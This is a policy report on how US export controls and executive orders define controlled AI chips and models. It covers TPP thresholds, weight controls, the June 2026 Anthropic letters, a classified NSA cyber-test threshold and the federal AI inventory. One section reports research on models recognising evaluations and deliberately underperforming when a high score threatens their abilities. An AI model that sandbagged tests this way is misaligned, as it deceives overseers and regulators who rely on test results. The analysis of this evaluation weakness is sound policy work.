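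The 2023 revision dropped the connection test, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence however slowly it communicates. This brought the A800 under the controls. To stop buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by replacing one large chip with several small ones, the bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a 200 mm² chip with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 9, so it needs a licence even though it would take three of them to exceed 4,800.

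Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 mm², the same as the H100's, which gives it a density of 2.9. The 2023 rule has a lower tier for moderately fast chips, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just below the TPP threshold of 2,400 and the density threshold of 3.2.

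| Chip | TPP | Connection speed | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Licence for China under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

The 2023 rule also depends partly on a chip's intended use. Some gaming cards are fast enough to exceed the 4,800 threshold, and the bureau did not want to treat every card sold to a games player as a military risk. It therefore created an exception for chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres, and for chips in the lower tier. The exporter notifies the bureau at least 25 days before shipping, with documents showing how the maker markets the chip.

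Companies complained that the 2022 rule was too complex. One told the bureau that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or hold back legitimate exports to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. A chip designer can now work out a product's status from a few numbers before manufacturing begins. This also allowed Nvidia to design the H20 to fit the limits precisely.

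TPP is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them. An LLM normally has to read its weights from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. A 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 GB/s, so it can read all the weights at most 57 times per second, compared with 48 for the original H100, which reads at 3,350 GB/s. The H20 can therefore generate text faster than the H100 with only 15% of its TPP. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain a licence for the H20 after all, because of the chip's memory and connection speeds.

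### H200-class chips for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The rule that followed on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

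The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The bureau gives both chips as examples and evidently fitted the limits to them. Both are far above the TPP threshold of 4,800 and remain controlled. The rule only changes how officials review licence applications, from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision.

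To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States, and sending it to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States;
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples there before export;
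- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A company that had shipped 600,000 units to American customers could send at most 300,000 to China. The exporter also has to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. The bureau expects about 100 more licence applications a year.

*BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (Loveless, 2026) describes a dispute over the 25% payment, which the government collects as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. Critics say the payment breaks a ban on charging fees for export licences, while supporters call it a lawful tariff on national security grounds.

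The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. By default, the bureau still refuses licences to ship the same chip to China from a third country.

### Model weights and classification 4E091

Chips have to be physically shipped, but a trillion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which created classification 4E091 for model weights.

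According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control initially applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt at any size. Closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if their training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. California later adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold.

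The exemption for weaker closed models meant that the control threshold could rise as published models improved. The regulatory text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) excludes from 4E091 any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. If a developer publishes an open model that performs as well as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is no longer controlled, even though the model itself has not changed.

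This design makes sense for a rule about secrecy, since a foreign military gains little by stealing a model weaker than one it can download. Unlike California's fixed threshold, it also stops covering models once they have fallen behind. But coverage doesn't depend on whether a model is dangerous. If the best open model could help someone build a weapon, every closed model up to that level would also be outside the rule.

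The rule required a licence to export model weights above the threshold to any country. An exception allowed companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners to move their weights abroad under security conditions, except to countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau would by default refuse licences for recipients from other countries. It also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

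Two limits on the rule became important in 2026. The rule let permanent employees of companies from the United States and the listed allies see the weights without a licence, whatever the employees' nationality. Its conditions for approved data centres also stated that offering access to a model through an API, which lets other programs send it requests, was not prohibited. Customers abroad could therefore keep using a model as long as they did not receive its weights.

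The same rule extended TPP from a measure of one chip to a cap on countries' chip imports. From 2025 to 2027, most countries outside the allied group could each import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

### A rule in force that nobody enforces

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced the rule's "rescission" and told enforcement staff not to apply it.

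The AI Diffusion Rule is still law, although many commentators have since described it as rescinded. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, examined the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records the department's explanation that it had only begun to rescind the rule. The department had not taken the steps needed to finish, so the rule "remains legally in effect".

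GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, because it set a general policy and changed companies' obligations in practice. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a rule to both houses of Congress before the rule can take effect. The department replied that it was only telling the public how it planned to use its discretion. GAO rejected this argument, but it cannot make the department enforce anything.

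The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of September 2026, alongside new export provisions from the president's AI Action Plan. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked on 26 August, still included instructions for adding up TPP for countries with an allocation.

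This is definitional drift caused by an official decision. The regulations require a licence for the weights of the most capable closed models, but the department has treated that requirement as void since before anyone had to comply with it. An engineer checking whether a model was controlled would have found that the regulations and the press release conflicted.

### The letters of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Officials later feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to help with cyberattacks.

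At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign national access, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

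The control was written for foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. These were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department kept Fable 5 blocked even though it was the version with more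 safeguards, giving more weight to who would use a model than to which version was safer.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), he wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming.

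According to Spencer Fane, the withdrawal letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company separately promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. The weights rule never gave the government any information about a frontier model, because nobody had to comply with it. The June letters were in force for 18 days and led only one developer to promise regular testing before release.

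### Whether a model or access to it can be an export

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown, this letter was new in treating an AI model as a controlled item and access to the model as an export.

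The regulations cover "technology", defined as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The AI Diffusion Rule applied this definition to weights. Mayer Brown writes that if the June letter meant the model itself, the department was for the first time treating something other than weights or source code as the controlled part of an AI system. The department did not identify which other item the model was needed for. The definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, when the word could not have meant LLMs. A lawyer who relied on that word today would be asking a court to accept a new meaning that nobody had enacted.

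Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the department might have been controlling.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives or handles the file, including foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive it |
| The model's answers | Users who get information needed for a controlled item, such as a cyberattack tool | The letter named models, not kinds of answer |
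| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | Remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

Weights fit the regulations best, but restricting only the weights would have left the service open to the public and could have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the safeguards that worried officials. The theory about answers is ingenious, because a user does receive an answer. But it would support blocking dangerous answers better than it would support cutting off someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless the filters were too weak to tell dangerous answers from harmless ones.

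Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

Treating chatbot use as an export is no easier when the user is a foreigner inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, asks whether using a chatbot involves any such release. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not enough; the technology has to be revealed. Someone who sends Fable a question receives text and never sees the weights, the design or the code.

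According to the essay, the department could reply that access gives away the technology, because another developer can distil a model from its answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

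Distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, so the comparison is not conclusive. But because distillation requires a very large number of answers, the risk would better justify limiting bulk use or banning particular customers than treating a single question from a Canadian accountant as an export.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would allow the bureau to regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. Even if the bill became law, the bureau would still have to show that a model, as distinct from its weights, is an item under its jurisdiction.

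### The government's grounds and the lawsuit

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The regulations also allow the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

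Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military use some basis in fact. The letter's scope is harder to justify, because it applied to foreign nationals from every country, while the military intelligence provision applies to a list of countries. The government could reasonably argue that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade through an account registered elsewhere. But that concern applies to any online service, and accepting it would extend a provision about a few countries to the whole world.

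The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only when it refused. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and produced nothing that other public models could not. Its later tests found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, gave the same results. The company also said that the department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong.

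If those tests are right, the letter did not distinguish Fable from its competitors by capability. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. They also requested the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting it, and asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

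According to Just Security, some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic again. In February the Defense Department had named the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The withdrawal after 18 days is evidence against a campaign to shut Anthropic down, but it does not explain why only Anthropic received a letter. A published test would have made the suspicion easier to check.

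A court might have resolved the legal questions. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and that a law protecting the free flow of "informational materials" covered the model and its answers.

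Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the letters is not impartial. No judge ruled on whether a model is technology or whether using one is an export, and the department can make the same claims again.

### Control by name

A control that names specific models is as precise as a definition can be. The letter did not cover unrelated software such as spam filters, and officials did not need to estimate anyone's training computation. The letter took effect the same day, while the AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare. It could also have covered a distilled model trained with far less than 10²⁶ operations. A control by name has no technical threshold for developers to design around, whereas Nvidia designed the H20 to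 fall just below the TPP threshold.

The letter's recall depends on what the government wanted to catch. It covered everything if the aim was to restrict these two models, but if the aim was to restrict a level of skill in cyberattacks, it left out every other model with the same skill, and Anthropic says there were several. The department published no description of the danger, so outsiders cannot tell which aim to measure recall against.

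Names can also be an unstable way to identify models. A company can give one model two names, as Anthropic did, and a successor with a new name may need a new letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check whether their software accessed either model through an alias, an automatic upgrade or another supplier's service. An American firm could have given foreign staff access to a controlled model without anyone at the firm having chosen that model.

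The greatest loss is predictability. Nvidia could calculate the H20's export status before making the chip. Anthropic had tested Fable with the government for weeks, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, but three days after launch the model needed a licence. Other developers had even less information, because such letters are normally confidential and this one became public only when Bloomberg obtained it. In his withdrawal letter, Lutnick reserves the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no hearing or appeal.

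This uncertainty can also affect companies that have received no letter. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that if a government intervenes in releases at all, companies need to know in advance what standard they must meet. It also warns that ad hoc decisions give other countries a reason to build their own frontier models or buy from less restrictive suppliers.

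Anthropic says that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts and applied equally to all developers. Rozenshtein likewise thinks the order had a plausible legal basis but no standard behind it, and that Congress should set one.

Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could act without Congress by using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items it wants to restrict before settling on a permanent classification. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish a description there, and every developer could compare its own models with it. Developers might then train models to stay just under the published line. With chips that was a loophole, because many H20s together can still do the work of a faster chip. But if the line were based on dangerous abilities, models kept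 under it would be less dangerous, which is the purpose of the control.

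## A US frontier threshold set by classified cyber tests

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category called the "covered frontier model". A model belongs to it if it passes a threshold in government tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", whatever its size, its training computation or its developer's revenue. Both the tests and the threshold are classified, so a developer can't check a model against them in advance the way Nvidia did with the H20.

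### How a model becomes covered

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out five steps:

1. **Tests.** The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.
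2. **Threshold.** The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. **Enquiry.** A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. **Access.** A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality and intellectual property.
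5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If the public release follows three weeks later, the government will have had the model for about seven weeks by then. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* writes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

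The order does not clearly state who applies the threshold to a particular model. It assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA right after a sentence about setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director both sets the threshold and judges models against it.

Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order therefore doesn't require developers to ask whether their models are covered, and they can release a covered model without giving the government access. According to Just Security, the administration would have legally needed either an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress to make the scheme compulsory.

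The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites the Commerce Department's letters and the case of OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and, according to a news report, got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Both events came before the framework was finished, so they aren't evidence of how officials treat covered models, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined.

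If joining is formally voluntary but required in practice, the classified threshold works like a legal boundary without the usual protections. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's assessment could not use the order to challenge that assessment.

### A finished framework that nobody has published

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Three days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. The official did not claim that the framework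 was classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

White House staff went through the document with companies the next day. Nvidia took part, and the participants discussed open-source models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what the document contained. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft and Meta among the companies with access to the details.

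CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found on 10 September that the administration had still not released it. Nor had it done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two pieces aren't independent.)

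Officials have disclosed a little about the testing since August. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role, but its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

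The deputy director's wish to see "all" models reflects a practical problem with any capability threshold. Finding the models that meet it requires also testing some that don't. If developers bring in only the models they suspect are covered, the NSA will miss any whose abilities the developers have underestimated.

### Small dangerous models and large harmless ones

A capability threshold can classify correctly some models that a compute threshold gets wrong. Suppose the NSA counts a model as covered if it solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. (The real test and pass mark are secret.) Four hypothetical models take the test:

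| Model | Training FLOP | Hacking tasks solved | Over California's compute threshold | Over the cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's largest general model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| A small model distilled from it and tuned for security work | 5 × 10²⁴ | 70% | No | Yes |
| A large general assistant trained on many languages but little code | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5% | Yes | No |
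| A small model that can help design a pathogen | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2% | No | No |

The cyber threshold covers the distilled model, which used a twentieth of the computation that would bring it under California's SB 53. It excludes the multilingual assistant, whose developer has to file reports in California. If cyberattacks are the only concern, the cyber threshold has perfect precision and recall in this example, while the compute threshold scores 50% on both.

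A threshold based on what a model can do also copes better with technical progress than one based on training compute. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can keep a model's training under a compute threshold, or greatly change its abilities afterwards with cheap fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A capability threshold still works in both cases, and when training methods become more efficient, provided that someone retests the model after any later changes.

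### How hard the testers try

A test result depends on the people running the test as well as on the model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each hacking task in a single attempt, and the testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. With *k* independent attempts, the expected share of tasks solved is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

- 1 attempt: 5%
- 10 attempts: 40%
- 13 attempts: 49%
- 14 attempts: 51%
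- 50 attempts: 92%

With a pass mark of 50%, the same model is outside the category if testers allow 13 attempts and inside it if they allow 14. In practice, extra attempts usually help less than this, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to repeat its mistake. Testers also choose how long the model may work on each attempt, which tools it has and how they word the instructions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effect of one of these choices in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It tested seven models on simulated networks, including a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off at the higher limit. An operator with a larger budget could get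 this improvement without any special skill.

A capability threshold therefore has to specify a level of effort as well as a score. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. The government has up to 30 days with a covered model before its partners get it, whereas criminals can experiment for years after its release. They may find methods that would have put an uncovered model over the threshold, but the model will stay uncovered unless somebody repeats the test.

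### When a model recognises the test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random example of each, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Newer models are far more capable than those tested, so 0.83 is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

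A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a capability threshold only if the model then performs worse. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) showed that this can happen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally solved 99% of a set of multiplication problems, but it solved only 34% after reading a document which indicated that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. A score can therefore fall by two thirds with no loss of ability. The researchers had planted the document, so the experiment doesn't show how often models underperform without such a prompt.

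A cyber threshold creates the same kind of incentive for a model to underperform, since a high score can delay or restrict its release. The developer has this incentive too. Testers can partly overcome underperformance by training the model on similar tasks, which often brings out abilities it was holding back, but this requires more access than just sending it questions. The terms of access are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't judge whether the NSA's testers can train the models they test.

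### Too late for some risks and blind to others

A compute threshold can alert a regulator before training begins, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. The order allows developers to ask about models under development, and testers could examine an unfinished version, but its score may be well below that of the finished model. By the time the NSA can reliably say that a model is covered, someone could already have stolen its weights, and the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks.

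The hacking test also does not measure some of the worst dangers. The pathogen model in the table scores 2% because its developer never trained it to hack. Large general models that are good at hacking tend to be good at science too, so a cyber test will catch many of them indirectly, but it is much less likely to catch a specialised biology model.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, is harder still to test. A model's hacking skill doesn't reliably indicate whether it will follow instructions or evade supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that the measures of loss of control that a federal scheme would rely on "do not yet exist". The executive order tells the agencies to assess only cyber capabilities, which testers already know how to measure, so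 its category omits the other hazards.

### What has to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models on the answers, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the internet, and the scores would then mean little. Publishing tasks based on unfixed software flaws would also help attackers.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. The NSA could describe the level of skill in words, for example "able to take over a typical hospital network without human help", and keep the questions and the exact pass mark secret. Developers could then use their own tests to estimate whether a model was likely to be covered. Ropes & Gray notes that they may not currently know this until the government tells them, and that they did not get the chance to comment on the criteria that companies normally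 get when a federal agency sets a standard. The critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that most employees at AI laboratories have no security clearance. The engineers who plan a training run may therefore not be allowed to know the threshold their model has to stay under.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* makes a narrower complaint. The government was testing models before the framework was finished, and the company concluded from the experience that developers need a "consistent and repeatable approach". A private briefing could meet that need for OpenAI, but not for a start-up that isn't among the invited companies and may not know its model is capable enough to concern the NSA.

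Foreign developers have another reason not to take part, because they would have to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. That probably excludes Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, unless the government tests the published versions itself.

Secrecy also hides changes in the definition from the public. Suppose the NSA counts twelve covered models this year, then raises its pass mark and counts only five next year. Even if Congress learned both totals, it couldn't tell whether models had become less dangerous or the agency had changed its standard. By contrast, when the Census Bureau changed its question on AI, anyone could compare the old and new wording and work out why the figures had jumped.

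Fewer public test results may soon be available to compare with the classified ones. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the investment site ValueTheMarkets, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek were among the few official findings on models below California's compute threshold.

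The arguments for keeping sensitive tests secret do not apply to the framework's procedures, such as how a developer makes an enquiry or who may become a trusted partner. The White House has not classified these procedures, and publishing them would not reveal any test questions.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified but have someone outside the NSA check the work. It worries that if one official both sets and applies the standard, nobody with the relevant expertise could catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared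 staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal would add time to a process that has at most 30 days for access. The assessors would also be more independent of developers than of the government, since many of these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a badly designed test, but might be slow to tell an important customer that its threshold was in the wrong place.

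The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank or a power company, and more so if its competitors don't have it. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly granting access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but published criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect.

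### Published hazard levels

In autumn 2026 several proposals in Washington went further and called for the government to define the danger publicly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes a public scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It models the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which determine, for example, which laboratories may handle Ebola. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and check whether the safeguards matched the hazard level.

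The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the pathogen model could rank near the top of the scale despite its 2% score in hacking. Having several levels would also reduce the effect of small differences in test results. A model that solved 49% of the tasks instead of 51% might get slightly lighter safeguards, whereas the order would exclude it from the category altogether.

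Six months looks too short, however, because the Institute for Security and Technology expected building the evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors to take several years. The comparison with biosafety is also imperfect. A laboratory can rely on a virus's classification because the virus changes little from year to year, but an AI model's level would need an expiry date because the model can become more dangerous when a user gives it better tools or a larger budget.

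Members of Congress have mostly focused on who should do the testing and what should follow from it. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). They include a testing role for the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had asked the Senate in a letter for binding standards set by the government and "transparent" independent evaluations.

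According to Hashim and colleagues, three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress by 4 December: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department organise evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, a requirement the executive order says it does not authorise.

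The wording of the threshold would matter far more under these powers than it does under a voluntary scheme. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). If such a penalty depended on a classified test, a developer could owe $30 million after a month without having had any way to know that the law covered its model.

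## The US federal inventory of AI uses

Anyone can download a list of the AI that civilian agencies use, whereas outsiders can't check which models pass the NSA's cyber tests. Most agencies must publish their own list every year, and the combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries. The inventory's definition of AI is broad enough to include both a frontier model and a program that sorts photographs, but the 2025 reporting rules often require an agency to write much less about the frontier model.

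President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to report. Its current policy is the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept the inventory.

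### Use cases

The inventory counts use cases, not systems or models. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. A tax office that uses one LLM to answer letters, check forms and translate leaflets could list three use cases. A border post that combines a face-matching model with a document-reading model could list one. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of OMB's data, refers to 3,611 "systems", but the number of entries doesn't show how many systems or models the agencies have.

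Agencies must list the AI uses they are planning, testing or operating, and must keep retired uses on the list for one more year. The duty covers AI inside other software and AI that a contractor runs for the agency. When officials are unsure whether to report something, OMB tells them to "err on the side of inclusion".

### No system too simple

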